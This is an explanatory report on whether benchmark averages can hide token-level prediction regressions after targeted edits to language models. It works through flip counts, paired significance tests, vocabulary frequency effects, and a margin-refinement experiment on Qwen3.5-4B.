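# Whether benchmark averages hide token-level regressions after targeted edits to a language model

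## What is a token-level regression, and how are edited models usually checked?

A language model reads and writes text as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Developers sometimes make a small change to a model after training, for example to correct one fact, and then compare the changed model with the original. A token-level regression occurs when the changed model predicts worse than the original, either at a single position in a text or across a whole kind of token, such as names or commas. Developers mostly compare the models by their average scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. These averages don't score names or commas separately, so they cannot show directly whether predictions of either got worse.

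### Scoring a sentence token by token

At every position in a text, the model uses the tokens so far to give each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of token i is e^(l_i) divided by the sum of e^(l_j) over the whole vocabulary, where l_i is the logit of token i. The margin is the gap between the two highest logits. When it is small, a slight change to the model can alter which token scores highest.

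The loss at a position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and lower is better. A model that split its probability evenly among five tokens at every position, always including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 5. Token accuracy, a cruder measure, is the share of positions at which the model gave the actual next token the highest probability.

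In this example with invented numbers, a model scores the sentence "The capital of Latvia is Riga." before and after an edit unrelated to Latvia. Scoring starts with the second word because the first has no context.

| Next token | Probability before | Probability after | Top choice before | Top choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.05 | 0.05 | wrong | wrong |
| of | 0.80 | 0.90 | right | right |
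| Latvia | 0.01 | 0.01 | wrong | wrong |
| is | 0.50 | 0.60 | right | right |
| Riga | 0.60 | 0.30 | right | wrong |
| . | 0.25 | 0.70 | wrong | right |

After the edit, the model no longer ranks Riga first as the capital of Latvia, yet the average loss falls from 1.74 to 1.63, perplexity falls from 5.7 to 5.1, and token accuracy stays at three out of six. By these measures the edit did no harm and may have helped slightly, because a better prediction of the full stop offsets the worse prediction of Riga. Suppose the model now gives Vilnius a probability of 0.40 and Riga 0.30. The margin in favour of the wrong city is then ln(0.40/0.30), or about 0.29.

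The full stop is scored after the real word "Riga", even if the model would have written a different word there. This is called teacher forcing, and it keeps one wrong prediction from affecting the scores of later tokens. A regression can also leave token accuracy unchanged. If the probability of "Riga" had fallen from 0.95 to 0.55, it would still have been the top prediction, and only the loss would have changed.

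### Which changes count as targeted edits

A targeted post-hoc edit is a small change to an already trained model, meant to alter one behaviour, fact or property and leave the rest alone. Knowledge editing is the clearest example. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as modifying selected knowledge while preserving whatever lies outside the edit's scope. The classic form represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Latvia, capital, Riga), and replaces the object. Some methods train a few chosen weights on the new fact. Others identify which layers hold the fact, then calculate an update and apply it to those layers.

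Targeted edits also include unlearning, which tries to make a model lose a piece of knowledge or a skill, and short optimisation runs on a finished model. For example, in *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds*, Brett (2026) used 200-step runs to widen the margins of Qwen3.5-4B.

These edits are all meant to leave everything else unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on example answers, and new model versions usually don't have this aim. Their developers want broad change and may accept some losses to get it. Compression shrinks a model, often by storing its weights in fewer bits. It changes nearly every weight but is meant to preserve behaviour. Broad updates and compression are useful comparisons, but a regression on an unrelated token means something different in each case. After a targeted edit, it means the edit has failed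 to leave everything else unchanged.

### Flips, and a test for their direction

The practice of looking for changes behind a steady accuracy score comes largely from work on compression. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reported that compressed models with nearly the same accuracy as the originals had changed many answers from correct to incorrect and many others from incorrect to correct. The paper called these changes flips. Flips can also be counted for tokens, and this report uses two summaries of the counts. Net correction is the number of wrong-to-right flips minus the number of right-to-wrong flips, and the flip ratio is the first number divided by the second. Both are useful because edits with the same net correction can break very different numbers of predictions. An edit that fixes 300 predictions and breaks 100 has a net correction of 200 and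 a flip ratio of 3. An edit that fixes 3,000 and breaks 2,800 has the same net correction but a flip ratio of about 1.07, and it breaks 28 times as many predictions.

A flip by itself proves little, because answers can flip even when the model hasn't changed. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged Llama-3.1 8B Instruct twice on 25,282 test questions. Accuracy moved by only 0.02 points, but 1.3 per cent of the answers flipped. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of operations. When two answers are nearly tied, a rounding difference can be enough to change which one the model gives.

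So the useful evidence is in the direction of the flips. Let b be the number of right-to-wrong flips and c the number of wrong-to-right flips. If the edit has no tendency to help or hurt, each flip is like a coin toss, and the difference b − c has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(b + c). Dividing one by the other gives

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

A large positive z indicates damage. In a one-sided test for damage at the usual 5 per cent level, the threshold is about 1.64. The square of z is the statistic Quinn McNemar published in 1947, and Kübler and colleagues adapted his test to check whether a model has got worse.

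Suppose an edit breaks 60 predictions and fixes 40 in a text of 10,000 tokens. Token accuracy drops by only 0.2 points, but z is 20/√100, or 2, which is some evidence of harm. A developer who treated the two accuracy scores as if they came from separate texts would, with accuracy near 50 per cent, calculate a standard error of about 0.7 points and dismiss the drop as noise. However, both scores come from the same text, and the two models were both right or both wrong at 9,900 positions. Counting only the 100 disagreements reduces the standard error to 0.1 points.

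When only a few items flip, the bell curve behind z is inaccurate, and exact coin-toss probabilities are better. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) includes a worked example of 20 paired items with 8 fixes and 1 break. Here z is −2.3, where the minus sign means improvement. The chance of a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, is about 2 per cent using the bell curve but 3.9 per cent using the exact calculation for nine coin tosses.

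The same arithmetic can be applied to individual tokens instead of whole questions. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) applies the exact test token by token to compare a Yiddish model with Llama 3.1 8B on finding the dictionary forms of words. However, the coin-toss reasoning assumes that the items are independent, and neighbouring tokens in a text are not, so a z computed over running text probably overstates the evidence somewhat.

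The test is also designed to detect only a net change, so it misses flips that cancel out. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes a compressed model that, on one subject test of 198 questions, got 34 answers (17.17 per cent) wrong that had been right before compression, and 34 right that had been wrong. The z is correctly zero because there was no net change, even though about a third of the answers had flipped. This is a small and noisy case, but the same thing could happen with tokens if an edited model started getting 34 names wrong and 34 commas right. Detecting this requires counting flips separately for each group of tokens. A frequency-stratified audit groups tokens by how often they occur, and a token-class audit groups them by kind, such as punctuation, function words (*the*, *of*, *they*) and names.

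### Rare tokens, rare words and little-known entities

Grouping tokens by frequency matters because a few tokens make up so much of any text. Under Zipf's law, the usual description of this pattern, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common (*A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, 2026). *Adam's Law* (2026) assumes the same of tokens, but notes that the fit is looser for the very rarest. If the law held exactly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the 100 most common would fill a little over 45 per cent of all positions, and the rarer half of the vocabulary would fill about 6 per cent.

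*Adam's Law* also suggests that a model predicts infrequent tokens less well because it saw few examples of them in training. This is plausible, but it describes the model before any edit, so it doesn't imply that an edit harms those tokens most.

Rare tokens, rare words and little-known entities are easy to confuse. A rare token is an entry in the model's vocabulary that seldom occurs in a stated body of text. The same token can be scarce in an encyclopedia and common in program code. A rare word is one that seldom occurs in the language, but its tokens can be common. For example, a model may well read "unputdownable" as *un*, *put*, *down* and *able*. A little-known entity is a person, place or thing that the training text seldom mentions, and its name can also consist of common tokens, as with an obscure village baker called John Baker. Many rare tokens are fragments of markup that don't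 name anything.

An audit by token frequency therefore measures rare tokens, and conclusions about obscure people or places need a further step. Brett, for instance, sorts tokens by their frequency in the evaluation text. It also uses a separate spelling rule that treats most capitalised tokens as "entity-like". This rule will include "Winter" at the start of a sentence, and it does not separate well-known places such as Paris from obscure ones.

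### What developers report after an edit

Published edits seldom come with audits of this sort. *RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026), which presents a method for repairing a model's recurring mistakes, reports a typical recent check. The method searches for a small set of rows in the model's weight matrices whose suppression turns wrong answers into right ones, then retrains only those rows on corrected answers. For a mixed collection of school-maths errors in Qwen3-8B, it selected about 1.5 per cent of the candidate rows, and retraining them raised the model's accuracy on the maths benchmark GSM8K from 80 to 91 per cent.

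To check whether the repair had damaged the rest of the model, they ran eight benchmarks other than the one the repair targeted, ranging from everyday common sense to high-school statistics. For each of 20 repair settings, they divided the average accuracy across the eight after the repair by the average before. The mean of these ratios was 99.4 per cent.

The 99.4 per cent retention figure is high, but it is an average of ratios of averages, so gains can hide losses at every stage. After the mixed maths repair, Qwen3-8B had the same eight-benchmark average as before, 66.63 per cent, although three benchmarks had risen by a point and three had fallen by a point. Changes that small may be noise. Noise is a less plausible explanation for the results of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after a repair on medical questions, where all eight benchmarks fell by one to four points each and retention was 95.8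 per cent. The 99.4 per cent average combines this result with others above 100 per cent. Liu and colleagues report the individual benchmark scores, so readers can see these changes, but their check of general ability measures nothing finer than accuracy on a single benchmark.

Wu and colleagues follow the same practice in knowledge editing. They add a training technique called FOVEATED to five existing editing methods, on two models, and test general ability with six benchmarks: MMLU (knowledge and reasoning), MRPC (spotting paraphrases), CoLA (judging grammar), RTE and NLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and SST-2 (sentiment). The scores are F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Adding FOVEATED changed the six-benchmark average by at most 4.3 points in either direction, and they conclude that general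 capability is broadly preserved.

The baseline for that 4.3 is the same editing method without FOVEATED, not the unedited model. The full table also includes the unedited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averaged 61.1. Editing it with the method μKE lowered the average to 51.6, and adding FOVEATED brought it to 53.5, still well below the unedited model. So benchmark averages can reveal damage when it is large. But LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights frozen, raised the Llama average from 61.1 to 62.0 while MMLU dropped from 32.2 to 29.2. Anyone reading only the average would have missed that drop, although some of it may be chance, since the table gives no error margins.

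An average of six benchmarks can hide a drop in one of them, and it can hide a drop in one class of tokens far more easily, because no benchmark in either set has a score for commas, pronouns or surnames. The first question about targeted edits is whether the benchmark average or overall token accuracy can hold steady or rise while, in some class of tokens fixed before anyone looks at the results, right-to-wrong flips outnumber wrong-to-right flips by more than chance would explain. The second is whether this happens with real edits. The sentence about Riga shows that it is arithmetically possible, but answering the second question requires flip counts for each class from actual edited models.

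## Why can an average stay flat while some tokens get worse?

An average can stay flat while some tokens get worse for four reasons. First, gains on some tokens can offset losses on others, as in the sentence about Riga, where a better prediction of the full stop made up for a worse prediction of the city. Second, the harmed tokens may be too rare to move the average. Third, the test may have too few questions to distinguish a small drop from chance. Fourth, many benchmarks only ask the model to pick from a list of answers, which it may still do well after it has stopped writing the right answer on its own. These problems call for different fixes, and a larger test set, for example, helps only with the third.

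### Small classes carry little weight

Sort every position in a text into classes, such as commas, pronouns and names. Let s_k be the share of positions that belong to class k, and Δ_k the change in the model's accuracy on that class. The original and the edited model read the same text, so the shares stay fixed, and the change in overall token accuracy is exactly

Δ = s_1Δ_1 + s_2Δ_2 + … + s_KΔ_K.

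If a class of tokens fills 1 per cent of positions and its accuracy falls by 10 points, overall token accuracy falls by 0.01 × 10, or 0.1 points. A gain of about 0.1 points across the other 99 per cent cancels the loss.

The mean loss follows the same rule. If the loss on that class rises by 0.5 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), the mean rises by 0.005 nats, and a perplexity of 10 becomes 10 × e^0.005, or about 10.05. Yet the model typically gives the tokens in that class only about 61 per cent of the probability it gave them before.

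On real text, a small share of a model's vocabulary can account for much of its average loss. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measured how much each vocabulary entry adds to the total loss. For Pythia-7B on a sample of web text, 5 per cent of the entries accounted for roughly half of it. Common tokens have a lower average loss than rare ones, but they occur so often that their total loss is still larger.

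Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, found a similar imbalance in benchmarks. The 2,500 most frequent words in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, make up about 74 per cent of its text. The same words make up 76 to 78 per cent of the tokens in ARC-Easy and SciQ, which test school science, and in HellaSwag, where the task is to predict how an everyday scene continues. In PIQA, a test of physical common sense, they make up about 72 per cent. All other words make up the remaining quarter or so of the text. But the answer to a question can depend on a single rare word, so rare words could decide more than a quarter of the answers.

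### Counting every kind of token equally

One remedy is to change the weights. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, used a token-balanced loss, which first averages the loss over all occurrences of each vocabulary entry and then averages those averages:

L_balanced = (1/V) × the sum over entries v of (mean loss on v),

where V is the number of entries. If a text contains 1,000 commas and one "Riga", the ordinary mean gives commas 1,000 times the weight of "Riga". The balanced mean gives them the same weight.

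The ordinary loss can rise much less than the balanced loss. Pinto and colleagues trained small language models on film reviews with different amounts of weight decay, a training setting that keeps pulling the model's weights towards zero. As they raised it from 0 to 1, the ordinary training loss rose from 0.051 to 0.068 nats, while the balanced loss rose from 0.066 to 0.163, an increase nearly six times as large. Accuracy fell only from 98.80 to 98.71 per cent, even when they computed it token by token, so here the models' probabilities changed much more than their top choices.

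This result comes from training models under unusual conditions. Losses this low mean the models had nearly memorised the reviews, and the figures come from those same reviews. The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary mean can understate harm to rare tokens, but it is no reason to expect that harm from a short edit.

Equal weighting also makes the average noisier, because an entry that occurs once in the test text counts as much as the comma, even though its score comes from a single prediction. Extreme values can also dominate the average. Magnusson and colleagues averaged perplexity equally over different sources of text. For a model trained only on filtered web pages, one average was almost entirely determined by a single source, scientific papers from arXiv, on which perplexity reached 391,171.

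Averaging losses instead of perplexities reduces the problem, since a perplexity of 391,171 is a loss of only about 12.9 nats. Even so, a balanced mean is more useful alongside the ordinary mean than as a replacement for it.

### Gains elsewhere offset the losses

When the tokens that get worse carry little weight in an average, their decline changes it only slightly. Gains on other tokens can cancel that decline or even make the average improve. In this invented example, an edit changes a model's predictions on a text of 10,000 tokens.

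| Class | Positions | Right before | Right after | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 1,500 | 900 | 990 | +6 points |
| Function words | 4,000 | 2,200 | 2,240 | +1 point |
| Other words | 4,000 | 1,600 | 1,560 | −1 point |
| Names | 500 | 200 | 125 | −15 points |
| All | 10,000 | 4,900 | 4,915 | +0.15 points |

Token accuracy rises from 49.00 to 49.15 per cent, although the model now misses more than a third of the names it used to get right. An average that counts the four classes equally falls from 48.75 to 46.5 per cent. Even this table could hide losses within a class, because the row for names would show no change if gains on famous names had offset losses on obscure ones.

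Chung and Kim measured an offset of this kind in real models. They trained models from scratch on the same text with vocabularies ranging from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. When a smaller vocabulary split a word into pieces, they added up the losses on the pieces so that the comparison was fair. Going from the smallest vocabulary to the largest lowered the average loss on the 2,500 most frequent words by about 0.1 nats, but raised it on the 20,000 rarest words from 11.2 to 13.4 nats. The overall loss still fell, from 3.179 to 3.136.

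A model's average loss can improve without its loss on rare words getting worse. When Chung and Kim compared the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, the larger model had a much lower loss on frequent words (2.55 against 3.01) and a slightly lower one on rare words (4.93 against 4.99). These comparisons are between separately trained models, so they don't show whether a targeted edit can also improve the average without hurting rare words.

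### Too few questions to see a small change

A benchmark score depends partly on which questions the benchmark happens to include. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. Under that assumption, a score p on n questions marked right or wrong has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n).

Brett's study uses six benchmarks. ARC-Challenge contains hard school-science questions. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence, and in LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage. In TruthfulQA MC1, each question has one true answer listed among common misconceptions. The other two benchmarks are HellaSwag and PIQA. The table gives the usual sizes of these test sets and the scores Brett reports for the unedited Qwen3.5-4B.

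| Benchmark | Questions | Score (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 52.8 | 1.46 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 75.1 | 0.43 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 70.9 | 1.28 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 78.4 | 0.96 |
| LAMBADA | 5,153 | 66.8 | 0.66 |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 817 | 35.4 | 1.67 |

If the six errors are independent, the standard error of the mean is the square root of the sum of their squares, divided by six, which is 0.47 points. ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA have only a tenth of the questions but contribute about 60 per cent of the variance, because the mean gives all six tests the same weight.

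Suppose a developer tests the original on one set of questions and the edited model on another. The standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.47, or 0.67 points, and the mean has to move by about 1.3 points to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. In practice both models answer the same questions. As with the flip test, that makes the comparison sharper, because questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. Miller gives the formula

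SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B,

where r is the correlation between the two models' results, question by question.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the variance of the paired difference on many benchmarks is about the same as the variance of one model's score. In Miller's formula, that corresponds to an r of about 0.5. The r between an edited model and its original should be much higher. If 5 per cent of the answers flip on each of the six benchmarks, half in each direction, the standard error of the change in the mean is 0.23 points, about a third of the unpaired figure.

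Even a paired test can be weak when the harm is confined to a small class of tokens. Suppose names fill 2,500 positions in a text of 250,000 tokens, and an edit breaks the predictions at 300 of them and fixes 50. For names alone, the z from the flip test is 250/√350, or about 13. If another 20,000 predictions flip elsewhere in the text, half each way, z for the whole text is 250/√20,350, or about 1.75, which barely passes the one-sided threshold. It is lower because the unrelated flips add noise without changing the net loss of 250 correct predictions.

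The standard error estimates how much the result might differ with other questions of the same kind. Wang points out that someone who cares only about the questions in the test can ignore that source of error. The six benchmarks above score probabilities directly and don't sample answers at random, so for that person a flat mean describes those 20,289 questions without sampling error.

### Choosing an answer is easier than producing it

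Five of the six benchmarks are multiple choice. The evaluation software compares only the probabilities the model gives the listed options and takes the most probable option as its answer. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.15 and each wrong option 0.02 therefore passes, even if it gives 0.30 to an unlisted word and would write that word if asked directly. In the sixth, LAMBADA, the right word must be more probable than every other word in the vocabulary.

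Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested how much this matters after pruning, a form of compression that deletes weights. They used the WANDA method to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B and gave the model 200 reading-comprehension questions in each of nine languages. The model answered every question twice, once in its own words and once by choosing among four options. The main analysis covers only the questions that the unpruned model had answered correctly both ways.

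After pruning, the model still chose the right option for 28 per cent of these questions but no longer wrote the right answer. The figure was 12 per cent in English, 39 per cent in Swahili and 50 per cent in Bengali. Mistral-7B-Instruct (39 per cent) and Phi-3-mini (50 per cent) showed the same pattern. As a share of the accuracy each format had to lose, accuracy fell by an average of 21 per cent for written answers and 5 per cent for multiple choice.

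In most of these cases the right answer had slipped only a little. Its first token had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of 151,936, so typically only two or three other tokens ranked above it. The median covers only questions that the model still got right in multiple choice, where large slips are less likely. But a separate test also suggests that the slips were small. When the model always took the most probable token, its accuracy fell from 46.9 to 37.8 per cent after pruning. When Wen and colleagues let it write ten answers with some randomness, at least one was right for 56.3 per cent of questions, almost the same as the 57.0 per cent before pruning.

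Some of the lost answers may not be errors, because the grading looked for the expected wording inside the model's answer. In the paper's example, the expected date for the discovery of the Azores was around 1427, and the pruned model's vaguer but compatible answer, "the 15th century", counted as a failure. The pattern also depends on the model, since the smaller Qwen3 models lost at least as much in multiple choice as in writing. Deleting half of a model's weights is a much harsher change than most targeted edits, but the mechanism carries over to them, because a small shift among the top few tokens can turn a right prediction into a wrong one while leaving multiple-choice scores unchanged.

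### Deleting rare tokens outright

*COMPACT* (Kwek and Yin, 2025) shrinks models by deleting the rarest tokens from the vocabulary and, in most settings, some of the model's internal channels as well. Three settings delete only vocabulary, which isolates the effect of losing those tokens. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks, six of them multiple choice.

| Model | Vocabulary before | Vocabulary after | Mean before | Mean after |
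|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 128,256 | 67,968 | 48.3 | 46.8 |
| Gemma 3-1B | 262,144 | 174,592 | 47.6 | 46.9 |
| Gemma 3-1B | 262,144 | 86,912 | 47.6 | 44.6 |

A model can never predict a token that has been deleted from its vocabulary, so its accuracy on deleted tokens is zero. But deleting a third of Gemma's vocabulary lowered its mean score by only 0.7 points, mainly because those tokens rarely appear in the benchmarks. When Kwek and Yin cut the vocabulary of another model, Qwen 2.5-0.5B, from about 152,000 tokens to 50,000, only 3.5 to 5.7 per cent of the words in the benchmark questions were split into tokens differently.

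After the deletion, the model can still build the same words from shorter tokens, so the experiment shows how little these benchmarks depend on rare tokens, not that the model has lost the words. Perplexity would have been an even worse guide. Kwek and Yin leave it out because a smaller vocabulary lowers perplexity by itself, which would have made the deletion look like an improvement.

The benchmarks picked up some damage. Llama's score on HellaSwag fell from 63.8 to 61.1, a drop of about four standard errors even without pairing the results by question. Other scores were already at chance level, so they had no room to fall. On MMLU, a four-option test where guessing earns 25 per cent, Gemma scored 24.9 before losing two-thirds of its vocabulary and 25.0 afterward.

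### What a flat average rules out

Damage to most of a text, or to most of a benchmark's questions, weighs heavily in the average, and only equally broad gains could hide it. Averages do fall when an edit causes damage this broad. For instance, the knowledge-editing method μKE lowered Llama's six-benchmark mean by nearly ten points. With the six benchmarks in Brett's study, even an unpaired comparison would usually detect a two-point fall, and a paired one a one-point fall.

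A flat mean is therefore good evidence against large, widespread damage to the abilities that the benchmarks test, provided the original model scored well above chance. It is weaker evidence about any single ability, as the drop in MMLU after the LoRA edit showed. The margin-refinement runs that Brett benchmarked show no sign of such widespread damage, with means between 63.1 and 63.6 per cent against 63.2 for the original model.

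## What did the margin-refinement experiment change, and what did its averages show?

Brett's study compared the original and edited models at the same 256,577 token positions, so it shows changes at individual positions that the averages hide. At the setting Brett considers safest, the mean of six benchmarks stayed at 63.2 per cent and token accuracy rose from 47.1 to 51.4 per cent, yet the edited model got 5,356 positions wrong that the original had got right. The edit widened margins, as Brett intended. It is much less certain that wider margins caused the gain in accuracy, because every run also included ordinary training on the text Brett used for the measurement.

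### Token regions and margins

The geometric idea behind the edit comes from Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*. At each position the model summarises the text so far in a vector h, called the hidden state. Its last layer holds one vector w_t for each vocabulary token t, the token's output row. The token's logit is the dot product of the two:

l_t = w_t · h.

Some models also add a constant to each token's logit. The region of "Riga" contains every hidden state that gives "Riga" the highest logit. On the border between two regions, the top two logits are equal, so the margin is zero. Mabrok calls this division of the space a Voronoi tessellation, after the kind of map that assigns every point to its nearest centre.

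An invented model with only two numbers in each vector can show how a margin is calculated. After "The capital of Latvia is", its hidden state is (2, 1).

| Token | Output row | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Vilnius | (1.0, 0.5) | 2 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Riga | (0.9, 0.4) | 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.2 |
| Tallinn | (0.5, 0.6) | 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.6 |

The wrong city leads by a margin of 2.5 − 2.2 = 0.3. If an edit changed the row for Riga to (1.1, 0.4), Riga's logit would rise from 2.2 to 2.6 and the model would answer correctly, but with a margin of only 0.1. The margin measures how far the top answer's logit is above the runner-up's, whether or not the top answer is correct.

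Mabrok measured margins on Wikipedia text in six older models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Their median margins lay between 0.49 and 0.64, and 40 to 51 per cent of positions had a margin below 0.5. Brett found a median of 1.03 for Qwen3.5-4B, with 30 per cent of positions below 0.5. A wider margin isn't necessarily an improvement, because some narrow margins are appropriate when several words fit the same context equally well. Mabrok suggests that no increase in model size would remove these narrow margins.

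### Two ways to widen a margin

Both of Brett's objectives start from cross-entropy, the average loss per token that ordinary training lowers. Each adds a second term, multiplied by a strength λ:

L = L_CE + λ × L_added.

In margin maximisation, the added term is

L_margin = −(mean margin over positions whose margin is below a threshold).

The margin term has a minus sign, so training raises the margins as it lowers the loss. At each selected position, the term raises the highest logit and lowers the second-highest. Brett does not state the threshold.

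The added term doesn't use the actual next token. In the example above, it would push up Vilnius, the wrong answer, and push down Riga, the correct one. Only cross-entropy would push Riga up.

The second objective uses Fisher distance, which measures how much a small push to the hidden state would change the model's probabilities. The calculation at each position has five steps:

1. Take the five tokens with the highest logits and apply softmax to those five alone, giving probabilities p_1 to p_5.
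2. Scale their output rows to length one, giving u_1 to u_5.
3. For a pair of tokens i and j, treat the difference δ = u_i − u_j as a push to the hidden state.
4. Work out how much the push would change each of the five scores, a_t = δ · u_t.
5. Take the variance of the five changes, weighted by the probabilities. Its square root is the Fisher distance d_ij.

If a push raised all five scores equally, softmax would return the same probabilities and the distance would be zero. The added term is then

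L_Fisher = −(mean over positions of the sum of p_i p_j d_ij over all pairs i ≠ j).

This formula doesn't directly reward wide margins. With only two tokens, the sum is 2(p_1p_2)^(3/2) × |u_1 − u_2|², which for fixed output rows is largest when the tokens are equally likely. A margin of 0.3 gives probabilities of about 57% and 43%, and the sum is then about 4.5 times as large as it is at 90% and 10%. Lowering the loss would therefore narrow the margin unless something else changed, such as the directions of the output rows. But Brett found that margins widened as λ rose, so the effect was probably indirect.

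### Nine short runs on sixty articles

Brett started each run from Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which has 4.2 billion text parameters and a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. Each run lasted 200 steps, with one text sequence per step. The optimiser, AdamW, adjusts the size of each weight's step to its recent gradients. At the learning rate of 0.00001, it moves a weight by roughly 0.00001 per step, so few weights can have moved by much more than 0.002 over a run.

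The margin-refinement experiment allowed every parameter of the text model to change. Qwen3.5-4B uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so changing how the model scores a token also changes how it represents that token as input.

The experiment used the validation split of WikiText-103, which consists of 60 Wikipedia articles. Brett divided it into 2,461 sequences of up to 512 tokens and used them for both optimisation and measurement. Each run had 200 steps with one sequence per step, so it could optimise on at most 200 sequences, about 8 per cent of the total. Most of the measured text was therefore not used for optimisation in a given run, although it came from the same collection and, presumably, often from the same articles.

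### Large changes under a flat mean

The table gives Brett's main results for the nine runs.

| Run | Median margin | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Flip ratio | Six-benchmark mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.030 | – | – | – | 63.2 |
| Margin, λ = 0.1 | 1.288 | 16,358 | 5,716 | 2.9 | no result |
| Margin, λ = 0.15 | 1.366 | 16,390 | 6,065 | 2.7 | 63.6 |
| Margin, λ = 0.3 | 1.571 | 16,680 | 7,910 | 2.1 | 63.6 |
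| Margin, λ = 1.0 | 1.932 | 16,719 | 39,108 | 0.4 | no result |
| Fisher, λ = 0.15 | 1.174 | 16,195 | 5,317 | 3.0 | 63.2 |
| Fisher, λ = 0.3 | 1.220 | 16,256 | 5,298 | 3.1 | 63.3 |
| Fisher, λ = 0.6 | 1.317 | 16,327 | 5,356 | 3.0 | 63.2 |
| Fisher, λ = 1.0 | 1.350 | 14,912 | 4,994 | 3.0 | 63.4 |
| Fisher, λ = 2.0 | 1.630 | 15,350 | 5,842 | 2.6 | 63.1 |

The original model predicted the correct token at about 120,800 positions. The Fisher run at λ = 0.6 got 4.4 per cent of those wrong and corrected about 12 per cent of the original model's errors. The flip test gives a z of about −75, so chance can't explain the net improvement on this text. Brett also reports a "churn" of 19.4 per cent, apparently the share of positions where the model's top choice changed. If so, the model replaced one wrong token with another at about 28,000 other positions, which doesn't affect token accuracy.

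None of the six benchmark scores moved by more than 0.1 points in that run. LAMBADA is the most informative here because it is the only one that tests word prediction directly. Token accuracy on WikiText rose by 4.3 points, but LAMBADA went from 66.8 to 66.7 per cent. A general improvement in predicting words should have raised the LAMBADA score too, so the gain on WikiText probably came from something more specific to that text.

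With margin maximisation at λ = 0.3, the mean across the six benchmarks rose from 63.2 to 63.6, but individual scores changed more. LAMBADA rose by 3.0 points and WinoGrande fell by 1.3. The average of the five benchmarks other than LAMBADA fell slightly. The drop in WinoGrande is about one standard error and may be noise, but the rise in LAMBADA is probably too large to be noise. LAMBADA was also higher at λ = 0.3 than at 0.15, which suggests that the margin term itself affected that score.

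Margin maximisation at λ = 1.0 did the most damage, breaking 39,108 predictions, nearly a third of those the original model had got right. Token accuracy fell to about 38 per cent, even though the median margin was the widest of any run. This run would have been the best test of whether benchmarks can detect heavy token-level damage, but Brett's benchmark table has no row for it. The flat benchmark averages come only from runs that fixed at least twice as many predictions as they broke.

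Brett concludes that the Fisher objective does less damage than margin maximisation. Comparing them at the same λ exaggerates the difference, because the two added terms are in different units and λ = 0.3 has a much stronger effect with one than with the other. Comparing runs that widened margins by similar amounts is fairer. Fisher at λ = 0.6 and margin maximisation at λ = 0.1 both reached a median of about 1.3, with 5,356 and 5,716 breakages respectively. The gap was larger at medians of about 1.6, where Fisher had 5,842 breakages and margin maximisation had 7,910. Fisher therefore seems to have an advantage, but mainly when margins are widened more.

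Brett attributes this advantage to changes in the second-ranked token. At about a quarter of positions, the top token stayed the same but a different token came second, usually with a wider margin. Brett argues that the Fisher objective avoids distorting the model's representations by replacing the second-ranked token with one that is easier to separate from the top token. But margin maximisation replaced the second-ranked token about as often, at 25 to 26 per cent of positions compared with 23 to 25 per cent for Fisher, so the replacements alone can't explain the difference in damage.

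### Accuracy by margin band can mislead

Brett also sorts the positions into bands by margin and gives the accuracy in each band before and after an edit. These are the figures for margin maximisation at λ = 0.3.

| Margin | Positions before | Accuracy before | Positions after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 77,000 | 21.6% | 46,000 | 21.5% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 49,000 | 31.5% | 38,000 | 27.4% |
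| 1 to 2 | 56,000 | 46.6% | 69,000 | 37.5% |
| 2 to 5 | 53,000 | 78.1% | 71,000 | 72.1% |
| 5 and above | 21,000 | 99.3% | 33,000 | 99.3% |
| All | 256,577 | 47.1% | 256,577 | 50.5% |

Accuracy rose overall, even though it fell or stayed level in every band, because the edit moved positions from low bands, where the model is usually wrong, to higher bands, where it is more often right.

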